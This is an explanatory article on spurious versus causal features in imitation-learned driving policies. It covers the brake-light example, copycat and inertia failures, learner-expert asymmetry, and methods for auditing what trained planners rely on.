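# Spurious and causal features in learned driving policies

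## How driving policies are learned, and what makes a feature causal or spurious

A driving policy is a function that maps a car's observations, such as camera images, its speed and a route instruction, to a driving action or a planned path. Most developers obtain one by training a neural network on recordings of an expert driver. The network learns to rely on whatever in the recordings predicts the expert's actions. Some of these features are causal, meaning they made the expert act, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, while others are spurious and only accompany the action, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that brakes because of the light can match the recordings almost perfectly and still hit the pedestrian. Researchers call this failure causal confusion, and work on it draws on imitation learning and the statistics of cause and effect.

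### Behavioural cloning and end-to-end planners

The basic training method is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the expert's recorded action for each recorded observation, much as one trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. The method dates back to Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith's *Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems* (1964). An early use of it in driving was ALVINN, a network of the late 1980s that mapped road images to steering commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues' survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), still finds imitation to be the dominant source of supervision, because logs of human driving are abundant, while interactive trials of dangerous situations are not.

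Suppose the recordings contain N pairs, each with an observation oᵢ and the expert's action or path yᵢ. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the training problem as a search for the parameters θ of the policy π that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, π(oᵢ; θ)),

where the loss ℓ measures the gap between the policy's output and the expert's. If yᵢ is a path given as a series of positions, ℓ is a regression loss on those positions. Planners built on a large pretrained model often encode the path as a string of discrete tokens instead, and then ℓ is cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the expert's token. Many developers go on to refine the cloned policy with rewards or preference comparisons, but cloning supplies the starting point. Nothing in the formula refers to why the expert acted. Any part of the observation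 that lowers the average loss will do.

A learned driving policy is now often an end-to-end planner, a jointly trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Such a network can still have internal structure. UniAD, an influential 2023 design, has stages for detecting and tracking objects, mapping the road and forecasting motion, all organised around the final plan.

Besides sensor data, most planners take in the ego status, meaning the controlled car's speed, acceleration and navigation command. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also includes the car's yaw angle. The planner needs the command because the same view of a junction calls for different steering when the route goes left than when it goes right. Guan and colleagues point out that, with joint training, the network may rely too much on ego status or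 route signals and underuse what the cameras show.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the evaluator replays recorded scenes. The policy receives each recorded observation and proposes a path, which the evaluator scores, commonly by the distance in metres between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. The car never follows the proposed path, so the next observation is always the next one in the log.

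In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car, and the next observation depends on where the car ends up. These tests usually run in a simulator. *DriveE2E* (2025) classifies tests by what controls the other road users and where the car's observations come from. In an open-loop test, the other road users' movements and the car's observations both come from the log, while in a typical closed-loop test, algorithms control the other road users and the simulator generates the observations. Some tests combine the two approaches, such as the DriveE2E benchmark, which generates the car's observations but moves the other road users along recorded tracks, so they never react to the car being tested.

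Open-loop tests are easy to run and use real sensor data, whereas simulators differ from real roads in appearance and traffic behaviour. But only closed-loop tests expose a policy to the consequences of its own mistakes. A policy that drifts slightly from the lane centre sees a slightly unfamiliar view, errs a little more, and drifts further, until it leaves the road. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates the standard worst-case result that if a cloned policy errs at a rate ε per step, its total error over T steps can grow with T²ε rather than the hoped-for Tε.

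Covariate shift is a difference between a model's inputs in training and its inputs in use. A driving policy causes much of this shift itself. Dauner and colleagues found that open-loop path scores do not predict closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists covariate shift among the reasons they gave, along with compounding errors and road users that do not react.

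### The brake light as a causal model

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of causal confusion. It describes two hypothetical networks with the same architecture, cloned from the same drives. Model A's input is an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B's is the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the indicator is on, so it uses an effect of braking as the cause.

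A structural causal model makes this precise. In the notation of Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, every variable gets an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and Uᵢ for random influences that the model leaves unexplained, which it takes to be independent of one another. The sign := works in one direction only: the right-hand side determines the left. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect turns the assignments into a graph.

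The brake-light case needs three variables at each moment t. Let Hₜ be 1 if there is a hazard ahead, Aₜ be 1 if the expert brakes, and Lₜ be 1 if the light is on in the image. A simple version of the model is:

- Hₜ := f(Hₜ₋₁, Uₜ), since a hazard present a moment ago is usually still there
- Aₜ := Hₜ, since the expert brakes for hazards
- Lₜ := Aₜ₋₁, since the image shows whether the brake was on a moment ago

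The graph has two branches:

Hₜ₋₁ → Hₜ → Aₜ

Hₜ₋₁ → Aₜ₋₁ → Lₜ

No arrow runs from the light Lₜ to the braking Aₜ, but the two are strongly correlated because both are effects of the earlier hazard Hₜ₋₁. A variable that influences both an input and the action, and so makes them correlate, is a confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also treats the road hazard as the common cause of the braking and the light. De Haan and colleagues draw a more general graph in which the confounder is the whole previous observation and action. In *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023) reserve the word for unobserved common causes, while Schölkopf and colleagues also allow observed ones. The wider sense fits here because a camera may well have filmed the hazard.

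Finding out whether the light influences the expert would require setting it from outside, for example by wiring the bulb to a hidden switch. This is an intervention, written do(Lₜ = 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as overriding a variable's normal equation while leaving all other equations unchanged, which removes the arrows pointing into that variable in the graph. Here Lₜ := 1 replaces Lₜ := Aₜ₋₁, so the light no longer depends on earlier braking.

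To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a hazard is present in 10% of frames and persists from one frame to the next with probability 95%. In the recordings, P(Aₜ = 1 | Lₜ = 1) is then 95%, while P(Aₜ = 1 | Lₜ = 0) is about 0.6%. With the hidden switch, P(Aₜ = 1 | do(Lₜ = 1)) and P(Aₜ = 1 | do(Lₜ = 0)) are both 10%, because the expert still brakes as often as there are hazards. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same distinction with umbrellas. Open umbrellas suggest that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain.

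A causal feature is an input that influences what the expert does, so changing it alone would change the action. A spurious feature predicts the expert's action in the data without influencing it. For example, if the expert brakes for a hazard and braking turns on an indicator light, the hazard is causal and the light is spurious.

De Haan and colleagues prove that this distinction matters for any policy meant to withstand covariate shift. They model a shift in the inputs as an intervention on them, so a robust policy must correctly model P(action | do(input)). The intervention removes every arrow into the inputs, so an input can then be related to the action only if an arrow runs from it to the action. Two models that agree on all interventions must therefore agree on which inputs have such an arrow. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those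 the graph implies.

Once the hazard is known, the light adds no information about the action: P(Aₜ | Hₜ, Lₜ) = P(Aₜ | Hₜ). A network that recognised every hazard would therefore not need the light. Real networks make mistakes about hazards, which vary widely in shape and distance, whereas the light always occupies the same few pixels. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to limited data and limited models. They deny that it is a causal problem when the recordings contain everything the expert used.

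### Why held-out recordings hide the error

The usual check on a trained network is to score it on data held out from training. This check does not expose a network that relies on the brake light. Under the numbers above, the rule "brake exactly when the light is on" is wrong only in the 1% of frames where braking starts or ends. The held-out frames come from the same expert in the same car, so they follow the same three assignments, and the rule is right in 99% of them too. Collecting more recordings would only make the 99% estimate more precise. If the network's best attempt at recognising hazards were right in 98% of frames, the brake-light rule would do better on both the training loss and the held-out score.

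When the rule drives, the policy sets Aₜ := Lₜ and the car still sets Lₜ := Aₜ₋₁, so Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ and the car never starts or stops braking. The 1% of frames that the rule got wrong were the only ones in which the expert started or stopped braking. There is also a covariate shift. A hazard ahead with the light off makes up 0.5% of the recorded frames, one frame per hazard, because the expert reacts at once. When the policy drives, a moving car meets every hazard with the light off, and the light stays off until the collision.

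De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and in three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the observation, as an extra number in the control tasks and as a small symbol drawn on the screen in the games. They trained networks with identical architectures on the same demonstrations, with and without this addition, and all of them reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the symbol had a lower held-out loss but scored lower when it played.

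The same reversal occurs in driving. De Haan and colleagues cite results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions as an input. The policy with past positions predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove in the game, it covered barely half the distance and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. This evidence is more natural than results from a symbol drawn on a game screen, but it is harder to interpret because past positions contain both useful information and traces of past actions, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

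Researchers still paint symbols onto camera frames because they know for certain that the symbols are spurious. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), for example, tests policies in the CARLA driving simulator on frames overlaid with icons that depend on the action but affect neither the car's motion nor the expert's choices.

### Spurious for which decision

Most machine learning research uses "spurious" more loosely. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), an analysis of 287 papers, found very few that relied on a causal definition. The rest judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it generalised, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), for instance, defines a spurious feature as one that correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. This definition is awkward for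 driving because the result depends on how the policy is tested. The brake light is not spurious when the test data are held-out recordings, but it is when the policy drives the car. A definition based on what influences the expert gives the same answer in both cases.

A feature is causal only with respect to a particular decision, as ego speed shows. A car's current speed limits where it can be in three seconds. A car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared still travels about 6 metres before it stops, and a car at rest that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared travels no more than 13.5 metres in that time. On the widely used nuScenes recordings, Li and colleagues tested a rule that continues straight at the current speed, and its average error for a three-second plan was only 1.33 metres. Speed is also a causal feature for the decision of when to brake,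 because an expert approaching a red light at twice the speed will start to brake much earlier.

At the red light itself, however, a car that is stopped in one frame is nearly always stopped in the next, so zero speed predicts "stay stopped" extremely well. The driver is waiting because the light is red, and will pull away when it turns green. A policy that stays stopped because its speed is zero has made the brake-light mistake, but deleting ego speed from its inputs would also remove information the planner needs to brake in time.

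The discussion so far assumes that the policy receives hazard, light and speed as separate variables. Speed does arrive this way, but a camera provides pixels, and many of them change when a pedestrian takes a single step. A causal representation is a learned encoding of such raw observations whose parts correspond to the separate causal variables of the scene. One part might represent the pedestrian and another the dashboard light.

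## How spurious features enter driving data and what they do on the road

Spurious features enter driving data in several ways. A car's observations contain traces of its past actions, which predict its next action because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing. Hazards often appear in recognisable surroundings, so those surroundings predict braking even when there is no hazard. An expert may also react to something the learner's sensors do not record, so the learner has to predict the reaction from whatever else is in view.

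### Copying the previous action

A single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving, so developers often give a policy several recent frames. But those frames also show how the policy's own car has just moved, and therefore what its driver just did. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call it the "copycat problem" when a policy learns to output the expert's previous action instead of the next one. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. Ordinary driving, observed through a history of frames, meets both conditions.

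For example, ten minutes of driving recorded at 10 frames per second contains 6,000 frames. If the expert starts braking 30 times and releases the brake 30 times, the brake changes state in 60 frames. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong in those 60 frames and right in the other 5,940, or 99% of all frames.

On the recordings, the last action is always the expert's, so this rule reproduces the expert's braking one frame, or a tenth of a second, late. Judged only by these outputs, the policy would look competent. In the car, however, the last action is the policy's own, so the car never starts to brake, just as with the brake-light rule. Recording at a higher frame rate makes the rule look even better. At 20 frames per second, the same drive yields 12,000 frames but still only 60 changes, so the rule is right 99.5% of the time.

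A trained network seldom follows the pure rule, because the images also carry some evidence about what the expert will do. In the example, frames without a change outnumber frames with one by 99 to 1, so a network whose probabilities match the data will predict a change only if its input is more than 99 times as likely in a frame with a change as in one without. A pedestrian stepping out right in front of the car may be strong enough evidence, but a distant car slowing down may not be.

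Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot-control tasks, using policies that received the current and previous observations. For each task, they trained a small separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. The cloned policies' actions were more predictable than the experts' in every task. The prediction error was about a third of the expert's for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and about a fortieth for Humanoid. The more predictable policies also tended to earn less reward relative to the expert, and some HalfCheetah robots never started to move. This suggests that the clones were not more predictable just because they averaged out random variation in the expert's actions.

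The best-known evidence for driving is the GTA V comparison mentioned earlier, from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The policies received the front-camera image and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed the car's past positions. The policies trained on 2.5 million frames, recorded at 12 frames per second while the game's own navigation system drove. Each policy then drove in eight places outside the training data, two on highways and six at urban intersections, with ten runs of about ten minutes in each. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over for a while, which counted as an intervention.

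| Orientation of the plan | Past positions shown | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel up | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel up | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

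The first two rows contain the figures that de Haan and colleagues cite, and the north-up policies show the same reversal. Perplexity here means the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so it can be below 1. Collision counts varied widely between runs, with a spread of ±5.72 around the 6.49, but every driving measure got worse in both orientations.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a coarse road map to the plan. The cars again drove less far and collided more often, but the held-out score got slightly worse, so only the history improved the score while worsening the driving. This happened even though they had added noise to the expert's controls every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include recoveries from errors. They attributed the poor driving to behavioural cloning overfitting to the expert's data, but overfitting in the usual sense would have worsened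 the held-out score. De Haan and colleagues' explanation, that history brings in traces of past actions, fits the improved score better.

### The inertia problem

A policy that receives one frame at a time can still infer something about its past actions from its speed reading. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that such policies stopped too often and then had trouble starting again, which they called the inertia problem. This is the red-light mistake described earlier. In a 30-second wait recorded at 10 frames per second, zero speed coincides with zero throttle in all but one of the 300 frames. A policy that relies on this correlation applies no throttle when the car is stopped, so the speed stays at zero and the policy keeps applying no throttle.

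Codevilla and colleagues' policies learned from an automated expert in the CARLA driving simulator. Each policy received a single image, the car's speed and a navigation command. To test the policies, the researchers created NoCrash, a benchmark with 25 routes at each of three traffic levels. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit without a serious collision. Running a red light does not end the episode.

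In the training town and weather, their best policy, trained on 10 hours of driving, succeeded in 97% of episodes on empty roads, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, its success rates fell to 90%, 56% and 24%. An earlier cloned policy reached 24%, 13% and 2% in the new conditions.

These success rates are weak evidence about inertia on their own, because most of the failures were collisions. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) break down the best policy's failures by cause in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. In dense traffic in the training town and weather, 55% of its episodes ended in a collision and only 3% ran out of time. This policy already included a speed-prediction task that Codevilla and colleagues had added to reduce inertia.

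Codevilla and colleagues measured inertia directly by counting the episodes in which the car stood still, without applying the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. They also compared the overall success of policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, averaging over four training runs for each amount, and most of the best results came from 10 hours.

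They attribute this to dataset bias. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so as recordings accumulate, common cases increase much faster than the variety of rare ones. A policy fitted to the larger set can then become better at waiting and cruising but worse at responding when it has to stop doing either. Because of the same bias, the policies also reacted better to cars whose model and colour were more common in the data.

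Chance in training also affects how a policy drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Across twelve training runs, the success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. Comparing one run with another therefore gives little evidence of whether a change to the training has reduced inertia.

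Cultrera and colleagues give inertia rates for a policy that received its own speed and its previous steering, throttle and brake commands. In the training weather, inertia caused failure in 17% of episodes in the empty town, 9% in regular traffic and 16% in dense traffic. In new weather, the rates were 40%, 20% and 22%. They suggest that the empty town was worst because the traffic light was the only cue to move off there, while in traffic, other cars pulling away could also get the policy moving.

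But the inertia problem does not explain every stalled car. Cultrera and colleagues built a second policy that rarely stalled and examined 50 episodes in which it still got stuck at traffic lights. They took the part of the image the network weighted most heavily and searched the training data for the parts it encoded most similarly. In 56% of the cases where the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light, and in another 18% they contained a pedestrian crossing. The network had apparently misread the scene, and waiting was the right response to what it had recognised. The fix for that fault would be better vision, not removing the speed input.

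### Copying and inertia in recent planners

The networks in these experiments are old, but some planners from 2025 and 2026 still have the same weaknesses. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *PlanT 2.0*. Their CARLA planner takes a list of objects and their positions instead of camera images, so they could change one thing in a scene and see how the plan changed.

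The expert that produced the training data pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the data a car that is already turning out nearly always has a clear road. Among other changes, Gerstenecker and colleagues manually rotated the car in four scenarios where oncoming traffic blocked the way. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. This is a form of copying, since the car's heading reflects the expert's earlier decision to go. On the road, a car that had begun to pull out would continue into oncoming traffic.

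Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's current speed out of PlanT 2.0's inputs because, in preliminary experiments, the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit of including it. Without it, the policy seemed to use the speed limit as a proxy for speed. When they raised the limit from 50 to 100 and 120 km/h in a scene with a pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian, as if the car were travelling faster and needed a longer braking distance. A slow-moving car might then brake too little, or even accelerate, to match the braking path the policy had learned.

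Planners that receive ego speed can depend on it heavily. Tang, Feng and colleagues, in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2026), fed false speeds to VAD, a 2023 planner that researchers still use as a baseline. With the speed reading set to zero, its average path error on the nuScenes recordings rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes, its success rate fell from 16.9% to 3.5%. The success rate of their own planner, which they designed to rely less on ego status, also fell, from 19.2% to 5.8%. Any planner that uses speed properly should do worse with a false reading, so these results show strong dependence but not how much of it is spurious.

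Long standstills are still common in some planners. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the time eight planners stood still on Bench2Drive. UniAD and VAD, both from 2023, were stationary for 46% and 48% of the time. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's true state, was stationary for 20%, so some waiting is normal on these routes. Among newer planners, SimLingo was stationary for 32% of the time, TransFuser v6 for 20% and SparseDriveV2 for 7%. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not investigate why each car stopped, so the extra standing time in UniAD and VAD is consistent with inertia but does not establish it.

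Learned planners also still fail in the opposite way, by driving on when they should stop. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested UniAD in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives. In one run, a car stood 20 metres ahead, and UniAD's planner drove on and hit it after 4 seconds. The planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 such scenarios.

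Look then replaced only the final planning stage with a conventional planner, which used UniAD's detections to search for a collision-free path and optimise it. This planner hit the standing car in 13 scenarios. So in many of the crashes, UniAD had detected enough to avoid the car, but its learned planner failed to use the information. Look mentions copied actions and ego status among the known shortcuts of learned planners, though the experiment does not show which input UniAD's planner relied on instead of the detections.

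### Scene context that accompanies braking

Some surroundings regularly accompany a hazard because a third factor brings the two together. Roadworks put cones and blocked lanes in the same place, and junctions bring together traffic lights, pedestrians and turning cars. A network may find the surroundings easier to recognise than the hazard and rely on them instead. It then brakes or swerves when the surroundings appear without the hazard, and may not react when the hazard appears without them. Unlike the correlation behind a copied action, this kind still holds when the policy itself is driving. A closed-loop test on familiar roads can therefore miss the fault, which may only show up in a new place.

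Surroundings can also be causal features. Careful drivers slow down for a junction even when it looks empty, and the expert that Codevilla and colleagues used slowed from 35 km/h to about 15 km/h in turns. A policy that slows at every junction may be imitating its expert correctly. A tester would have to change the junction and the hazard separately to find out.

Gerstenecker and colleagues made changes of this kind to a CARLA scene in which roadworks block the car's lane. When they moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path when they moved the roadworks to the side of the road. When they put the roadworks back in the lane but removed the cones behind the warning sign, the planned path ran straight into the sign. The policy had learned to make a fixed manoeuvre when it detected cones, wherever the obstacle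 was.

They attribute the fault to the training scenarios, in which the obstacles vary so little that the policy never needs to determine whether something is in the way. The planner receives the exact position of every object on its list, so poor vision cannot be the cause. The results come from individual altered scenes and do not show how often the fault would cause a crash.

In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car, and the expert brakes. PlanT 2.0 learned to start braking before the parked car moved. Its plans cover the next two seconds, so the training data for the moments just before the car pulls out already include the expert's braking. The arrangement of parked cars is also unique to this scenario, so the policy can recognise it in advance.

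This early braking can lead to a collision. In CARLA, the moment the parked car pulls out depends partly on the approaching car's speed, so if the policy brakes early, the parked car pulls out later than it ever did in the training data. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the policy's car less than 6 metres from the parked car, the policy planned to drive on at 36 km/h. The fault depends partly on how CARLA triggers its scenarios, and real parked cars have no such trigger. But recordings of real drives may contain similar spurious cues, especially if they cover the same streets many times.

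Scene context can also distort a policy's predictions of other cars' motion. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes a case in which a car in the next lane starts to cut in front of the policy's car. Cars on straight lanes usually continue straight, so the lane markings predict straight motion. The baseline planner followed this pattern, did not account for the other car's sideways movement and planned to continue straight, risking a collision. This is a single case chosen to illustrate a proposed remedy, but the mechanism is the same as with the cones.

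### Experts that know more than the learner

In a simulator, developers can record an expert that knows far more than the policy trained on its driving. PDM-Lite, a common expert in CARLA, reads the exact position and motion of other road users from the simulator, while its learners often have only cameras and other sensors. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, call such mismatches learner-expert asymmetry. They distinguish differences in what the expert and the learner can see (visibility), how precisely they know it (uncertainty) and how much they know about the route (intent).

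A harmless object can become a spurious feature when the expert sees something the learner cannot. Suppose one parked van in ten hides a pedestrian from the learner's camera but not from the expert, who brakes at 5 metres per second squared only for pedestrians. The learner's images show only the vans. A policy trained to minimise squared error will learn the average, braking at 0.5 metres per second squared beside every van. This is unnecessary at nine vans in ten and far too weak at the one hiding a pedestrian. More recordings from the same expert would not help, because the pedestrian would be missing from those images too.

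A simpler case is PlanT 2.0, which learned from the expert PDM-Lite. On some rural bends, oncoming cars cut into the policy's lane while a fence limits the room on the other side. The expert accounts for the fence, but PlanT 2.0 does not receive fences as input. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that the policy repeatedly hit the fences.

Uncertainty asymmetry leads to safety margins that are too small for the learner. An expert that knows every position exactly can safely pass very close to an obstacle. A learner that copies the same path with small errors will sometimes scrape the obstacle, as PlanT 2.0 did when it returned to its lane too early. The learner may be reacting to the right obstacle, rather than to a spurious feature, but imitating a manoeuvre that only the expert could perform safely.

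To test how much these asymmetries matter, Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert and kept the learner's network the same. Their modified version of PDM-Lite, called LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, and its visibility checks also account for weather and time of day. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes for nearby visible hazards even when it predicts no collision, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic. They then recorded a dataset of the same size as the original, covering the same places.

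They measured the effect with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. On Longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 routes, each about 2 kilometres long, the learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive, where the routes are about 150 metres long, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. Both comparisons average three training runs. The new expert scored about the same as the old one (73 for both on Longest6 v2, and 96.8 against 97.0 on Bench2Drive), so a better expert does not explain the learner's improvement.

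The experiment does not separate the effect of hiding unseen road users from the effect of more cautious driving, which might have helped even a learner that had picked up no spurious features. Nguyen and colleagues also do not settle whether the findings apply to human experts. Human drivers do not read a simulator's state, but they may hear a siren or look over a shoulder at something outside the cameras' view.

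Intent asymmetry is a difference in what the expert and the learner know about the route. The expert, PDM-Lite, follows a detailed route, whereas the learner in this experiment received only a single target point ahead. In the recordings, the expert's path almost always leads towards that point, so steering towards it predicts the path well. The point is a valid guide to where the car should go, but it does not show whether the way is clear. When the point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the learner steered sharply towards it and ignored nearby traffic.

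These failures remained after the change of expert, so Nguyen and colleagues also changed the network. They removed a late processing stage that gave the target point too much influence, which raised the score on Longest6 v2 from 34.1 to 40.7. Supplying the previous and next target points along with the current one raised the score further, to 42.1. Most kinds of infraction became less frequent, but the car strayed from its route more often, because steering toward the target point had also brought it back when it drifted off course.

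## Finding out what a trained policy relies on

Researchers found most of the faults described so far by suspecting a particular input and changing it. They rotated the car, moved the roadworks or set the speed reading to zero, then checked how the plan changed. An audit applies the same procedure systematically to a finished policy. The auditor chooses an input, changes or removes it, measures how far the plan moves, and decides whether that movement was warranted. Measuring the movement requires only access to the policy, but judging whether it was warranted also requires knowledge of driving from outside the policy and its training data. Audit methods differ mainly in where they get that knowledge.

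### Removing an input and measuring the change

In the simplest audit, the policy π plans once with the full observation o and once without input i. The influence of the input is the distance between the two plans:

rᵢ = ‖π(o) − π(o without i)‖

If a feature is removed from the policy's input and everything else stays the same, any change in the plan must come from the removal. The removal changes the input, not the road itself. It can show that the feature influences the policy, but not that the feature is causal, which would mean that it influences the expert.

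Removing an object is easy when the policy receives a list of objects, as PlanT 2.0 does. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, deleted each object in turn from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and recorded how PlanT 2.0's planned speed and path changed. Reordering the same objects also shifts the plan slightly, though the traffic is unchanged, so they measured these shifts and set a noise floor at the 99th percentile. An object counted as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. These thresholds exclude noise but also miss weaker influences, such as an object that slows the car by 5 km/h without changing its path.

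If the policy receives camera images, the auditor has to edit the object out of them. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model that fills in the background and erases the object's shadow and reflections. They corrected the object outlines by hand and discarded scenes where the edit left a clue, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights.

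A less demanding method is to blank out parts of the image. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the images from six cameras into small regions and searched for those that mattered most to the plan. They scored each set of regions by how little the plan changed when the planner saw only those regions (sufficiency) and how much it changed when they were missing (necessity). Necessity alone can mislead, because blanking almost any large area disturbs a planner. A blanked image also looks unlike the training data, so the plan may change because the image is strange rather than because an object is missing.

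They applied the method to UniAD and two other planners on the nuScenes recordings. Measures of how concentrated a planner's reliance was helped predict which plans would hit something, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number and layout of objects in the scene scored only 0.55 to 0.64. Concentrated reliance is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not show that the reliance is spurious, since a planner that concentrates on a pedestrian directly ahead may be doing the right thing.

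Removing one input at a time can miss a cause. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two pedestrians blocking the road. If the auditor removes either one, the other still blocks the road and the plan stays the same, so both appear irrelevant.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose either pedestrian is enough to make the car stop. Whichever is added first changes the plan and the second changes nothing, so each gets half the credit. The exact calculation needs up to 2ⁿ runs of the policy for n inputs, so *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that predict the motion of road users, uses only a sample of the orders.

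Their results also show that an audit applies only to the network the auditor tested. They trained five networks with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, and calculated which surrounding road users improved each network's predictions. Repeated runs of the same network gave consistent results, but results from different networks agreed little more than expected by chance. If the same is true of planners, developers need to repeat the audit after every retraining.

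### Why influence alone cannot identify a shortcut

Suppose a policy brakes for a pedestrian in the road, and also brakes for a mailbox on the pavement because the recorded drivers often happened to brake near mailboxes. Removing either object changes the plan, and the mailbox may have the larger influence because it is easier to recognise. Influence measures how much the policy relies on an object, so a large influence doesn't show that the reliance is a mistake. A policy should rely heavily on pedestrians in the road.

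A large influence also doesn't mean that the policy responds correctly. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed PlanT 2.0's car at different distances from roadworks in its lane. The policy planned a good path around them from a moderate distance, but when the car was closer, it failed to make the lane change steeper and the planned path ran into the roadworks. A removal test would correctly show that the policy relied on the roadworks, but it would not reveal this fault.

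An auditor could check whether an object's influence stays the same in different conditions. A policy that brakes for billboards only in sunshine is probably using a shortcut. But a shortcut that works in all weather would pass, and a policy that is sensibly more careful around pedestrians at night would fail. Methods that learn from several environments have the same problem.

An auditor needs a standard independent of the policy for what should affect its decisions. People can label the relevant road users, a simulator can rerun the scene without one of them, or a rule can estimate which objects could physically block the vehicle's path.

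### Human labels in the CausalAgents benchmark

Roelofs and colleagues collected human labels for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains the recorded tracks of road users around Waymo's self-driving cars. Labellers watched 20-second clips and marked every road user that influenced the Waymo car. Five people labelled each clip, and a road user counted as relevant if any of them marked it. This cautious rule was meant to ensure that unmarked road users really were irrelevant. On average, only 13% of road users counted as relevant. Of those, 24% were marked by only one of the five labellers, which shows how subjective the judgement is.

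The researchers then deleted all the road users labeled irrelevant and had several networks predict the car's path again. If the labels are right, the car would have driven the same way without those road users, so a good network's prediction should not change. But the error on each scene changed by an average of 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the network.

Deleting the irrelevant road users from a scene typically changed the prediction error of a network called MultiPath++ by 0.141 metres, up or down. The average error across all scenes rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because predictions improved in 43% of scenes and partly offset the larger errors in others.

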